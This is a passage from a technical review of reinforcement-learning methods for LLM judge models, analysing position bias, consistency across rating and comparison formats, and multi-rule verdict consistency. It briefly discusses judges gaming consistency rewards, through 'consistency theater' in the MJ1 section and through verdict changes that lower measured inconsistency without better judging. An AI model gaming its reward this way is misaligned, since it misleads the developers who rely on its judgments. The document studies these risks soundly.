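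Most developers of judge models already use reinforcement learning, so the dispute is about which reward to use. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant approach, which is GRPO or a similar method with a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not.

### Judges rewarded only for correct verdicts

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how answer order affects such judges. They ran each benchmark with the answers in their original order, with every pair swapped, and with the order chosen at random for each pair.

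RRM-7B, a judge trained to reason through reinforcement learning, did worst. On PPE-IFEval, which compares answers to prompts with checkable instructions, it was right on 75.8% of pairs with the answers in one order and 29.6% in the other, so its verdict must have changed on at least 46% of pairs. With the order mixed, its accuracy was 51.0%, about the same as guessing. On IFBench, another test of instruction following, its accuracy was 74.2% in one order and 30.2% in the other.

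Averaged over six benchmarks, RRM-7B's accuracy differed by 22.1 points between the two answer orders. The gaps were 4.6 and 6.2 points for two versions of RM-R1-7B, which were also trained with reinforcement learning. These gaps can understate how often a judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in overall accuracy.

In *J4R*, Xu and colleagues measured how often judges picked the same answer in a pair when its order was swapped. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the larger RM-R1 models were no more consistent than CompassJudger-7B, a small judge from supervised training. The 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 picked the same answer in both orders on 65.5% of pairs and the 32-billion-parameter version on 66.4%, compared with 67.2% for CompassJudger-7B.

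### How J4R compares judgments across orders

Xu and colleagues call their method equivalent initial state GRPO, or EIS-GRPO. The "initial state" is the prompt, and two prompts are equivalent if they differ only in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. For a judge, the two equivalent prompts contain the same question and the same two answers in opposite orders. The method would also work with paraphrased questions or reordered multiple-choice options.

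Training on one pair goes as follows. The judge writes 16 judgments with the better answer first, where the correct verdict is "A", and 16 with the better answer second, where the correct verdict is "B". Each judgment earns 1 for the correct verdict and 0 for the wrong one, plus 0.5 for following the output format or minus 0.5 for breaking it. The method then computes an advantage for judgment i in order ℓ:

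$$\hat{A}_{i,\ell} = \underbrace{\frac{r_{i,\ell} - \operatorname{mean}(\text{all 32 rewards})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{all 32 rewards})}}_{\text{joint term}} + \underbrace{\frac{r_{i,\ell} - \operatorname{mean}(\text{16 rewards in order } \ell)}{\operatorname{std}(\text{16 rewards in order } \ell)}}_{\text{within-order term}}$$

The within-order term is ordinary GRPO. The joint term compares each judgment with the judgments from both orders. The update must change the probability of each judgment given the prompt that produced it, because "A" is correct for one prompt and wrong for the other.

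The difference is clearest for a judge that always answers "A". Suppose it writes two judgments in each order, all in the correct format, so that the format reward is the same for every judgment and drops out:

| Position of the better answer | Verdicts | Rewards for correctness | Within-order term | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | +1, +1 |
| Second | A, A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

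If a judge always answers "A", its rewards are identical within each order, so ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from the pair. Pooling the rewards across both orders gives a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantage is +1 when the better answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. The update makes "A" more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

Groups like these are common even when the judge doesn't always choose the same slot. A judge that answers "A" with probability 0.95 will give 16 identical verdicts in a row 44% of the time.

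The joint term doesn't reward the judge just for agreeing across orders. If the judge picks the worse answer in every judgment in both orders, all the rewards are equal, so both terms are 0 and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

### Why the joint term is not enough by itself

Xu and colleagues also trained a judge with the joint term alone, and it barely improved. They explain the failure with an invented example in which the judge does well in one order and badly in the other:

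| Judgments | Reward | Joint term | Within-order term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong order, 12 better ones | 1.5 | +1.04 | +0.58 | +1.62 |
| Strong order, 4 worse ones | 1.0 | +0.28 | −1.73 | −1.45 |
| Weak order, 4 better ones | 1.0 | +0.28 | +1.73 | +2.02 |
| Weak order, 12 worse ones | 0.0 | −1.23 | −0.58 | −1.81 |

The joint term gives +0.28 both to the worst judgments in the strong order and to the best in the weak order. The rare good judgments in the weak order are the most important ones for training the judge, but the joint term reinforces them only weakly because the strong order contains many judgments with higher rewards. Adding the within-order term fixes this. The example is plausible, but Xu and colleagues don't show that this weak reinforcement is what went wrong in the actual training run.

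The joint term also links the two answer orders only loosely. It uses rewards from the other order just to set the number it subtracts and the number it divides by. In methods of this type, subtracting the same number from every reward for a prompt makes the updates more or less noisy but leaves their average direction roughly unchanged. EIS-GRPO therefore still rewards correct verdicts individually, as GRPO does, and has no separate objective for agreement. Its main benefit may be that it gets some signal from groups in which every verdict is the same.

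### Results on a judge that had already been trained

J4R is one of the more direct tests of repairing a judge after supervised training, because CompassJudger-7B had already been through that training. Xu and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to mathematics and reading-comprehension problems, then continued training the judge on them in several ways. The table shows their results on JudgeBench (JB) and ReasoningJudgeBench (RJB).

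| Further training | Consistent accuracy, JB | Consistent accuracy, RJB | Order consistency, JB | Order consistency, RJB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.14% | 37.69% | 68.86% | 68.58% |
| SFT | 42.86% | 32.97% | 62.86% | 57.11% |
| DPO | 46.57% | 38.84% | 68.29% | 69.66% |
| GRPO, each pair in one order | 52.00% | 41.34% | 73.43% | 75.52% |
| GRPO, each pair in both orders | 51.71% | 42.01% | 77.71% | 77.95% |
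| Joint term only | 49.14% | 37.96% | 69.43% | 68.58% |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.86% | 45.04% | 81.14% | 80.51% |

The fairest comparison is between EIS-GRPO and GRPO on the same pairs in both orders. GRPO had twice the training time and still did worse on all four numbers. With equal training time and 16 judgments per prompt, it reached 51.14% and 76.00% on JudgeBench.

However, most of the gain in consistency came from training on both orders without linking them. On JudgeBench, GRPO on both orders raised order consistency by 8.9 points, and EIS-GRPO added another 3.4. GRPO raised consistent accuracy by only 2.6 points, and EIS-GRPO added another 5.2. On ReasoningJudgeBench, GRPO produced more than half of the gain on both measures.

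JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the extra 5.2 points amount to 18 pairs, and the extra 3.4 points to 12. Results on the larger ReasoningJudgeBench differ in the same direction, which makes luck a less likely explanation. However, the table gives only one result for each method and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

The number of judgments per pair also matters. On ReasoningJudgeBench, EIS-GRPO reached a consistent accuracy of 40.93% with 16 judgments per pair, 40.66% with 24, 45.04% with 32 and 44.71% with 64. Xu and colleagues conclude that the method needs enough judgments to contrast the two orders. With 16 or 24 judgments, EIS-GRPO did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO with 32 judgments on pairs in one order. The gain of more than four points between 24 and 32 judgments could also partly reflect variation between runs.

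The SFT and DPO results are weaker evidence than they appear. Both methods used judgments from a teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B, which Xu and colleagues suspect caused the decline after SFT. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the teacher was hardly a better judge than its student, CompassJudger-7B. Its consistent accuracy was 38.84%, compared with the student's 37.69%, and its order consistency was lower, at 67.16% compared with 68.58%.

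The GRPO runs trained the judge on its own judgments rather than a teacher's, so they differ from SFT in both the source of the text and how the loss treats it. Supervised training on CompassJudger's own correct judgments would have separated these two factors, but the comparison doesn't include it. The results show that copying this teacher made the judge worse, but they don't show that SFT can't help.

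Earlier supervised training did give the judge a head start. Xu and colleagues also applied EIS-GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. Its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 38.86% to 52.29%, a larger gain than CompassJudger's, but it finished 4.6 points lower. (The training pairs are all reasoning problems, and CompassJudger lost some of its ability to judge chat.)

### Rewarding only two correct verdicts

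*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the reward to link the two answer orders. It processes both orders of a pair in the same training batch, and the judge earns a reward of 1 only if it picks the better answer in both, and nothing if it is right in only one.

The judge from the earlier example, which is right with probability 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, would earn this reward with probability 0.36. Raising the weaker order from 0.4 to 0.5 would increase this to 0.45, while raising the stronger order from 0.9 to 1.0 would increase it only to 0.40. The joint reward therefore favors improving the weaker order, whereas an ordinary reward for correct verdicts would increase equally in both cases.

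SFT on swapped copies has a similar property, at least at the verdict token, because its loss on the two copies also depends on the product of the two probabilities. J1 adds training on reasoning that the model wrote itself.

A judge that always answers "A" also learns nothing from a pair under the joint reward, a problem that J4R's joint term avoids. Such a judge is never right in both orders, so all its rewards are 0. The reward can only have an effect if the judge is right in both orders at least occasionally.

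Whitehouse and colleagues trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs, 17,000 from real users' prompts and 5,000 from mathematics problems. For most of the user prompts, the worse answer responds to a deliberately altered version of the request, so the correct verdict is known without human labels. They tested the judges on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs of answers whose correctness a program can check. The table reports a failure to decide when a pairwise judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped, or when a pointwise judge gives both answers the same score.

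| Judge | PPE: consistent accuracy | PPE: flips or ties | JudgeBench: consistent accuracy | JudgeBench: flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, before training | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| 8B pairwise, one order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| 8B pairwise, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| 8B pairwise, joint reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |
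| 70B pairwise, both orders | 61.2% | 21.9% | 60.0% | 20.6% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 60.0% | 16.6% |

PPE Correctness provides the best evidence for the link. Showing the judge both orders as separate examples made almost no difference, and the flip rate stayed at about 37%. With the joint reward, the flip rate fell by 8.1 points and consistent accuracy rose by 4.8. The set is large enough that chance variation among the test pairs can't explain these changes. However, accuracy in a single order didn't improve: it went from 59.2% to 58.4% in one order and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other.

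On JudgeBench, most of the gain in consistent accuracy came from data in both orders, which raised it by 5.4 points. The joint reward added another 3.4 points, or about 12 pairs out of 350, and lowered the flip rate by only 1.7 more points.

Whitehouse and colleagues report no run with the joint reward for the 70-billion-parameter model, so it isn't clear whether the benefit holds at that size. The larger model flipped less often even without the joint reward. Their main benchmark results at both sizes come from judges trained on both orders without the joint reward.

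Another comparison in the paper isolates the training method better than J4R does, because EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs as J1 but with two rounds of DPO. At 8 billion parameters, EvalPlanner's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench was 30.3%, against 42.0% for J1 with both orders and no joint reward. At 70 billion, the scores were closer, at 56.6% and 60.0%. On PPE Correctness, the smaller EvalPlanner flipped on 25.7% of pairs, less often than any pairwise J1 judge of its size, but its consistent accuracy was only 37.3%.

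### Training a pointwise judge from pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues also removed the order problem by training a judge, Pointwise-J1, that sees one answer at a time. Pointwise training usually requires a human score for each answer, which is harder to collect than a preference between two answers, but Pointwise-J1 can be trained on preferences alone. It rates each answer in a pair separately, from 0 to 10 with one decimal place allowed, and receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score.

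This reward also links two judgments, since neither score is right or wrong without the other. If the judge gives the better answer a 6, it earns the reward for giving the worse answer a 5 but not for giving it a 7.

At 8 billion parameters, the pointwise judge had a consistent accuracy of 57.7% on JudgeBench, against 45.4% for the best pairwise judge, but this measure is easier for pointwise judges. A pointwise judge needs to rank the pair correctly only once, while a pairwise judge must choose correctly in both orders. Random scores without ties would therefore succeed 50% of the time, against 25% for a pairwise judge that guesses. Even before any training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 46.3% on JudgeBench when it rated answers separately, slightly more than the best pairwise judge reached after training.

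A more even comparison gives half credit for a tie and averages a pairwise judge's accuracy over the two orders:

| Size and benchmark | Pointwise, ties at half credit | Best pairwise, average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, PPE Correctness | 58.5% | 58.8% |
| 8B, JudgeBench | 61.7% | 58.5% |
| 70B, PPE Correctness | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| 70B, JudgeBench | 68.3% | 70.8% |

Most of the pointwise advantage disappears. The pointwise judge stays ahead only on JudgeBench at the smaller size, and at 70 billion parameters the pairwise judge is slightly ahead on both benchmarks. Even on the original measure, the two larger judges both score 60.0% on JudgeBench. The pointwise judge gained only 2.3 points there from the larger model, and its rate of ties rose from 8.0% to 16.6%.

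Ties are a bigger problem when the answers differ in subtler ways. On PPE Preference, a set of human preferences from everyday chats, the larger pointwise judge agreed with people on 50.6% of pairs, and the pairwise judge on 66.3%. Averaging 32 ratings of each answer raised the pointwise figure to 65.1%, presumably because averages rarely tie. A developer who chooses the pointwise judge to avoid running each comparison twice may therefore have to rate each answer many times instead.

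### The link after supervised training, and judges without it

J1 starts from general instruction-tuned Llama models, so its results don't show what a joint reward would do to a judge already trained by SFT on judgments. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) does apply reinforcement learning to such a judge, which compares answers that contain images. The judge first learns by SFT from another model's reasoning, then by GRPO with rewards for format, correctness and consistency.

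The consistency check reuses the judge's notes about the images. It swaps the two answers in the prompt and in those notes, discards the judge's evaluation and scores, and has the judge write those parts again. The judge earns an extra reward of 1 if its preference now points to the other label, since that means it still prefers the same answer. Each pair yields 32 original judgments and 32 swapped ones, and a judgment's advantage is how far its reward falls above or below the average for all 64.

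As described, the extra reward depends only on whether the preference follows the swap, so a judgment that is wrong in both orders would receive as much of it as one that is right in both. Kumar and colleagues limit this problem by skipping any pair on which all the original judgments are wrong. J1 gives no reward for consistent mistakes.

Before Kumar and colleagues added the consistency reward, the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards it chose the two about equally often. This is good evidence that its average preference for the first position shrank, but flips in opposite directions could cancel out in the totals, and the paper reports no flip rate for individual pairs. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could learn "consistency theater", producing coherent text that stays consistent when the answers are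 swapped but doesn't depend on the images.

In *ConsistRM* (2026), ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning raised the consistency score by 1.4 points, while a version that used consistency in the training signal raised it by 5.3 points.

Some judges do well without a link between the two answer orders. Rubric-ARM, trained by Xu, Liu and colleagues, first writes a list of criteria and then compares the answers against it. Its rewards covered only correctness and format, and training randomized the order of the answers. Its accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 points between the two orders. Rubric-RM, a related judge with only supervised training, had a gap of 2.5 points, which was smaller than the gap for either version of RM-R1-7B.

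These gaps may make both judges look steadier than they are. Whitehouse and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter judge, trained on both orders, had a gap of only 0.8 points on PPE Correctness but changed its verdict with the order on 36.8% of pairs. Xu, Liu and colleagues still run Rubric-ARM in both orders when they use it to train other models. For DPO they discard pairs with conflicting verdicts, and for online reinforcement learning they average the two results.

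*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the view that training must link the two orders, because its developers measured consistency pair by pair. They had several strong models discuss pairs of answers, kept about 8,500 discussions that ended in the correct verdict, and trained Qwen3-14B to reproduce them. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards for the correct outcome, useful discussion, efficiency and format, but none of these rewards compares the two orders.

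On 620 JudgeBench pairs, JudgePanel's judge picked the same answer in both orders 82.61% of the time and the right answer in both 67.98% of the time. Skywork-Critic-70B, a much larger judge trained with supervised learning, scored 79.35% and 54.68% on the same pairs. J4R's order consistency of 81.14% comes from a smaller set of JudgeBench pairs and an older model half the size, so these numbers can't rank the two methods. But JudgePanel shows that a judge can become about as consistent as J4R without a training signal that depends on both orders. J4R and J1 compared training with and without such a signal on the same data, and it helped in both, so it seems useful but not required.

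## The case for staged training across ratings, comparisons and rules

A judge that picks the same answer in both orders can still be inconsistent in other ways. It may rate that answer lower than the other one, or it may find a violation when checking a single rule but none when checking a long list that includes that rule. A reward that links the two orders doesn't address these inconsistencies. Yang and colleagues want a judge to be consistent across formats as well as orders, and each of their three training stages is meant to teach one property.

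### One judge for several formats

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained SFR-Judge, an earlier judge model, on three formats without linking them: rating single answers, comparing pairs, and classifying whether an answer meets a requirement. They started from general instruction-tuned models with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters and trained them in a single stage with combined DPO and SFT losses.

In 70% of the preference pairs, both outputs are critiques with verdicts, written by Llama-3.1-70B, and only the preferred one reaches the correct verdict. Another 15% contain the verdicts without the critiques, because only a few tokens of a long critique state the verdict and Wang and colleagues reasoned that the rest dilute the training signal. The remaining 15% train the judge to reconstruct an answer. The preferred output is the real answer, and the rejected one is an attempt by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

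Wang and colleagues tested partial versions of this recipe on the 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows averages over seven comparison, two classification and four rating benchmarks.

| Training | Comparisons, accuracy | Classifications, accuracy | Ratings, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| SFT only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| SFT and DPO, no bare verdicts | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
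| SFT and DPO, no reconstruction | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Full recipe | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

SFT alone produced most of the gain in ratings, and DPO produced most of the gain in comparisons. Leaving out the bare verdicts lowered the comparison score by 4.6 points, a large effect for 15% of the data. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 84.3% on comparisons, against 76.8% for GPT-4o, and roughly matched GPT-4o on the other two tasks. These comparison scores somewhat overstate every judge's performance, because on six of the seven benchmarks Wang and colleagues tested both response orders and reported the better result.

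Training also made the judges much more consistent when the order of the answers was swapped. With the same prompts, consistency rose from 71.9% to 89.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 69.3% to 90.1% for the 12-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues tried three prompts on the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, some with explicit warnings about position and length, but its consistency stayed between 72% and 74%.

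On EvalBiasBench, where the worse answer has a superficial appeal such as length, the same model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 85.0%. Accuracy fell from 69% to 54% in one category, in which the user forgets to attach a text and the better answer asks for it. Judging by the percentages, that is a difference of only two pairs out of 13.

It isn't clear what made SFR-Judge more consistent. Wang and colleagues give no order consistency for the model with SFT alone, and their data include OffsetBias, a training set that targets known judge biases. One side experiment suggests that ordinary preference pairs can account for part of the improvement. When the rejected judgments came from the 70-billion-parameter teacher instead of a weaker model, they were harder to tell from good ones. Order consistency then rose from 80.7% to 85.9%, while accuracy on comparisons rose by only 1.3 points. In J4R,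 DPO with the same teacher left CompassJudger-7B's consistency almost unchanged, but that experiment used far less data and harder test problems.

Wang and colleagues scored each format separately. They didn't check whether a judge's ratings agreed with its comparisons of the same answers, which is the problem FairJudge addresses.

### FairJudge's three stages

Yang and colleagues presented FairJudge at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. Its largest version starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that also handles images. They built the training data from records like JudgeLM's, which contain scores for both answers in a pair, and raised the share of hard pairs from 6.1% to 16.8%.

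In the SFT stage, each example contains the task, reference information, the answers and an explicit rubric, and the model learns to write its reasoning and then a judgment. In some examples it has to write the rubric itself. The DPO stage then trains the model to prefer sound judgments over biased ones. Yang and colleagues vary the order, length, formatting and reasoning style, as well as the model that wrote the text, so that the judge learns to ignore these differences.

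In the GRPO stage, the judge meets the same answers both as a rating task and as a comparison. Yang and colleagues describe the reward as higher for groups of judgments that agree across the two formats. The formula in their appendix works differently:

$$r = \begin{cases} \max(2 - |g - v|,\ 0) & \text{for a rating } v \\ 2 & \text{for a comparison whose verdict matches } g \\ 0 & \text{for any other verdict} \end{cases}$$

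Here g is the reference. When the judge rates an answer, g is a score, and when it compares two answers, g is the winner determined by their reference scores. The reward for a rating or a comparison doesn't include the judge's own output from the other task.

Suppose the reference scores are 7 for answer A and 6 for answer B, so A should win. The table shows what three judges would earn.

| Ratings of A and B | Verdict | Rewards | Total | Formats agree? |
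|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | A | 1, 1 and 2 | 4 | No |
| 6 and 7 | B | 1, 1 and 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 7 and 6 | A | 2, 2 and 2 | 6 | Yes |

The judge in the first row contradicts itself but receives twice the reward of the judge in the second row, which is consistently wrong. The judge is rewarded for correctness in each format, so the reward leads to agreement between formats only when the judge gets both right. This protects the judge from learning consistent mistakes, but it doesn't push directly towards agreement in the way Yang and colleagues describe.

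On Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, FairJudge's ratings and comparisons agreed for 65.52% of items after all three training stages, up from 60.59% before training. They still conflicted on about a third of items. The starting model already scored higher than the other judges tested, which ranged from 46% to 54%. The benchmark comes from the same data pipeline as the training set, so the gain could be smaller on other material. Yang and colleagues also do not report cross-format consistency for a judge trained without the GRPO stage, so it is unclear whether that stage produced the improvement.

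The DPO stage is even harder to assess. Yang and colleagues write that FairJudge "reduces selected non-semantic biases", but none of their result tables gives a flip rate or any other direct measure of bias. They do report accuracy with each stage removed. The next table gives their macro-F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and weight the three verdicts "A", "B" and "tie" equally.

| Training | PandaLM test set | JudgeLM test set | FairJudge benchmark |
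|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.05 | 59.93 | 59.54 |
| Without SFT | 68.74 | 63.86 | 57.86 |
| Without DPO | 70.05 | 66.11 | 59.64 |
| Without GRPO | 69.45 | 63.95 | 59.69 |
| All three stages | 72.18 | 66.78 | 67.63 |

Removing SFT gives the lowest score on all three test sets. An earlier version of the paper said that removing GRPO hurt most. In the ICML version, Yang and colleagues correct this and call SFT the most fundamental stage. However, removing SFT lowers the score by only 0.09 points more than removing GRPO does on the JudgeLM test set, and by only 0.71 points more on the PandaLM set, which has human labels.

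The largest apparent effect of removing SFT, the fall to 57.86 on the FairJudge benchmark, may be an error. An appendix table lists the same agreement, precision, recall and F1 for a different variant of FairJudge, and two separate models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places on all four.

No combination of two stages improves macro-F1 noticeably over the untrained model, but all three together add eight points. Macro-F1 exaggerates the jump because ties are rare but count for a third of the score. Agreement with the labels rises more evenly, from 66.35% without training to 68.15–68.85% with two stages and 71.50% with three.

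Training with all three stages gives the best agreement of the trained variants on every test set. But the stages' effects seem to overlap a good deal. On the PandaLM set, DPO and GRPO without SFT on judgments produced about four-fifths of the total gain in F1. Yang and colleagues also didn't try the stages in another order or mix all the data in one stage. Their results support using the three kinds of training together more strongly than they support the idea that each teaches a separate property.

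### Whole rule sets and single rules

A judge applying a long rubric or code of conduct can also contradict itself, because it can check the rules one at a time or all at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether a 10-year-old can safely take melatonin, and an AI replies that this is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the reply broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole rule set, including that rule.

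Liao and colleagues code a verdict of "violated" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "not violated" as 0. For a scenario s and a rule set C with rules c₁, c₂ and so on, the judge is inconsistent if

$$Y_C(s) \neq \max_i Y_{c_i}(s)$$

The left side is the judge's verdict on the whole set of rules, and the right side is its most severe verdict on any single rule. Breaking one rule therefore counts as violating the whole set.

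One study tested six judges on 500 conversations using a simplified version of OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. They were almost always more lenient when they saw a rule among the others. Some rules concern style, such as being concise, but others are meant as hard limits, such as staying within an agreed scope of action.

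When Liao and colleagues required judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict nearly always followed from the individual verdicts. The contradiction arose because judges interpreted each rule differently when it was presented with other rules than when it was presented alone. Requiring a verdict on every rule didn't reliably help, since it reduced inconsistency with the separate checks for three judges and increased it for two.

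They then trained one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B, with GRPO. Before training, the model checked each rule separately, twice, and these verdicts stayed fixed as the target. Let a₀(s) be the most severe of them. An overall verdict then earns

$$r(s, \hat{Y}_C) = \hat{P}\left[\hat{Y}_C(s) = a_0(s)\right]$$

The reward is a probability because repeated checks of the same rule can give different results. Suppose the judge finds each of two rules violated in half of its checks and never finds the other rules violated. If the checks are independent, there is a 75% chance that it finds at least one rule violated. An overall verdict of "violated" then earns 0.75, and "not violated" earns 0.25. Unlike FairJudge's reward, this one uses no outside labels and directly rewards the judge for agreeing with itself.

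On new conversations, the inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. A judge could lower this rate without judging better, for example by changing its verdicts on single rules to fit its overall verdict, or by giving the same overall verdict every time. Liao and colleagues added a penalty to discourage the first and checked for both. Training changed 3.7% of the judge's verdicts on single rules and 36.4% of its overall verdicts, and the judge still used all three answers. These checks are good evidence that training changed the overall verdicts, as intended. The judge's average reasoning length also rose from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

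Liao and colleagues don't show that the new verdicts are better. The training target fails an answer if the judge finds that it breaks any one rule, so false alarms accumulate as the rule set grows. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks, and the errors are independent, it will fail a faultless answer on at least one of 57 rules about 68% of the time. Part of the growth in inconsistency could come from these false alarms rather than from leniency when the judge checks all the rules together, and training would then teach the judge to repeat them. Liao and colleagues have no correct verdicts to test this against, because the model spec leaves room for interpretation.

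They acknowledge that the opposite approach, training the verdicts on single rules to match the overall verdict, would be equally valid, and write that whoever designs the judge should make the choice explicitly. Courts also read a rule in light of the rules around it, but statutes usually state which rule takes precedence. Liao and colleagues got a similar benefit by leaving the judge unchanged and having an AI system revise the rule set. The two revised sets they selected include explicit priorities and exemptions. These sets made 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations consistent while making 4.0% inconsistent.

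### Training a pointwise judge from comparisons

If a judge only gives ratings and every comparison is derived from them, the ratings and comparisons can't conflict and the preferences can't form a cycle. Pointwise-J1 showed that such a judge can learn from preferences alone. *Rubric-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a judge that works through a list of criteria.

Rubric-ARROW consists of two models. One writes the criteria for a prompt, and the other marks each criterion as true or false for a single answer. A weighted count of the true marks would leave many answers tied, so Jiang and colleagues use the judge's probabilities instead:

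$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\left(p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}\right)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k. If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.95 and "false" 0.05, the criterion contributes 0.9 before weighting. At 0.6 and 0.4 it contributes only 0.2, although a simple tally would count both judgments as "true".

Training begins with SFT on judgments from GPT-5-mini, limited to pairs in which it scored the preferred answer higher. GRPO then trains the two models in alternation. When the judge is being trained, it scores each answer in a pair several times. A score for the preferred answer gets a reward of 1 if it is above the rejected answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer gets 1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. All other scores get 0.

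Suppose the judge gives the preferred answer scores of 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4, and the rejected answer scores of 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. The 0.6 earns a reward because it is above the rejected answer's average, and the 0.1 earns one because it is below the preferred answer's average. The 0.2 and the 0.5 earn nothing. All four rewards go into one GRPO group, so the update favours high scores for the preferred answer and low scores for the rejected one.

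Comparing with an average makes the reward less noisy than comparing two single scores. If the scores vary normally with standard deviation σ and their true means differ by Δ, Jiang and colleagues prove that each comparison recovers the human preference with probability

$$J_n = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where n is the number of scores per answer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, the probability is 76% with one score per answer and 81% with four.

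Across ten benchmark categories, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model behind Rubric-ARROW averaged 57.3% accuracy when it was only prompted to write criteria and rate answers. The average rose to 69.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 73.1% after reinforcement learning. A vote over five runs raised the final average to 75.6%. As with FairJudge, the later stage helped, but supervised training seems to have produced more of the improvement.

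Probability scores helped more on InfoBench than on IFBench, both tests of instruction following. On InfoBench, counting true marks gave 312 correct rankings, 36 wrong ones and 140 ties. Using probabilities raised the number correct to 408 out of 488, or 83.6%, compared with about 78.3% if each tie had been settled by a coin toss. On IFBench, probabilities did only slightly better than a coin toss, at 70.9% against 70.4%. Jiang and colleagues instead compare the probabilities with a control that replaces every score with a random one. That control also spoils many correct rankings, so the comparison exaggerates how well the probabilities break ties.

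### Which format should give way

A developer who wants ratings and comparisons to agree has to decide which of them to correct. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue for trusting ratings. They recorded which of two chatbot answers each judge preferred, then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. Across four Llama and Qwen judges, the rewrite reversed about 35% of preferences from direct comparisons and about 9% of those from ratings.

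Those figures could partly reflect how coarse ratings are, since a judge that gave nearly every answer a 6 would rarely change its preference, regardless of the rewrite. Another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues addresses this by using answers of known quality. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions, and a program checked whether each answer had followed them. When both answers had followed all three, the correct result was a tie. Ratings tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while comparisons tied on only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties.

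They then paired an answer that followed every instruction with one that broke some of them. The judges could usually identify the better answer, whether they rated answers or compared them. When the worse answer sounded assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of ratings barely changed. This is better evidence than the flip rates because it shows that the ratings stayed correct as well as consistent.

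It covers a narrow task, though. Anyone can check a formatting instruction without seeing a second answer, and tone is irrelevant by design. In an ordinary chat, tone may be part of what people want, and small differences can decide which answer they prefer. On such pairs, Whitehouse and colleagues' larger pointwise judge did much worse than the pairwise version because of ties. With GPT-4.1-Mini writing the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judging, Jiang and colleagues found an even larger gap, with 71.3% accuracy for comparisons and 42.1% for ratings. The ratings figure is below 50%, which suggests that ties again counted as errors.

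Ratings also seem to depend more on careful reasoning than comparisons do. When Wang, Xu and colleagues had their 8-billion-parameter judge skip the written critique, the correlation between its ratings and the reference scores fell from 0.68 to 0.58, while its accuracy in comparisons fell by less than a point. Tripathi and colleagues took preferences and scores from the probabilities of the answer tokens, and left reasoning before the verdict to later work. Ratings may therefore work better when a criterion is explicit and checkable, and comparisons when the difference is subtle and style legitimately counts.

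Some contradictions may not be worth removing. If conflicts between formats cluster on close pairs, as Brocai and Becker found for other inconsistencies, a developer who only needs a ranking could accept either format's result. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that even qualified human evaluators gave inconsistent and circular preferences, particularly on harder questions.

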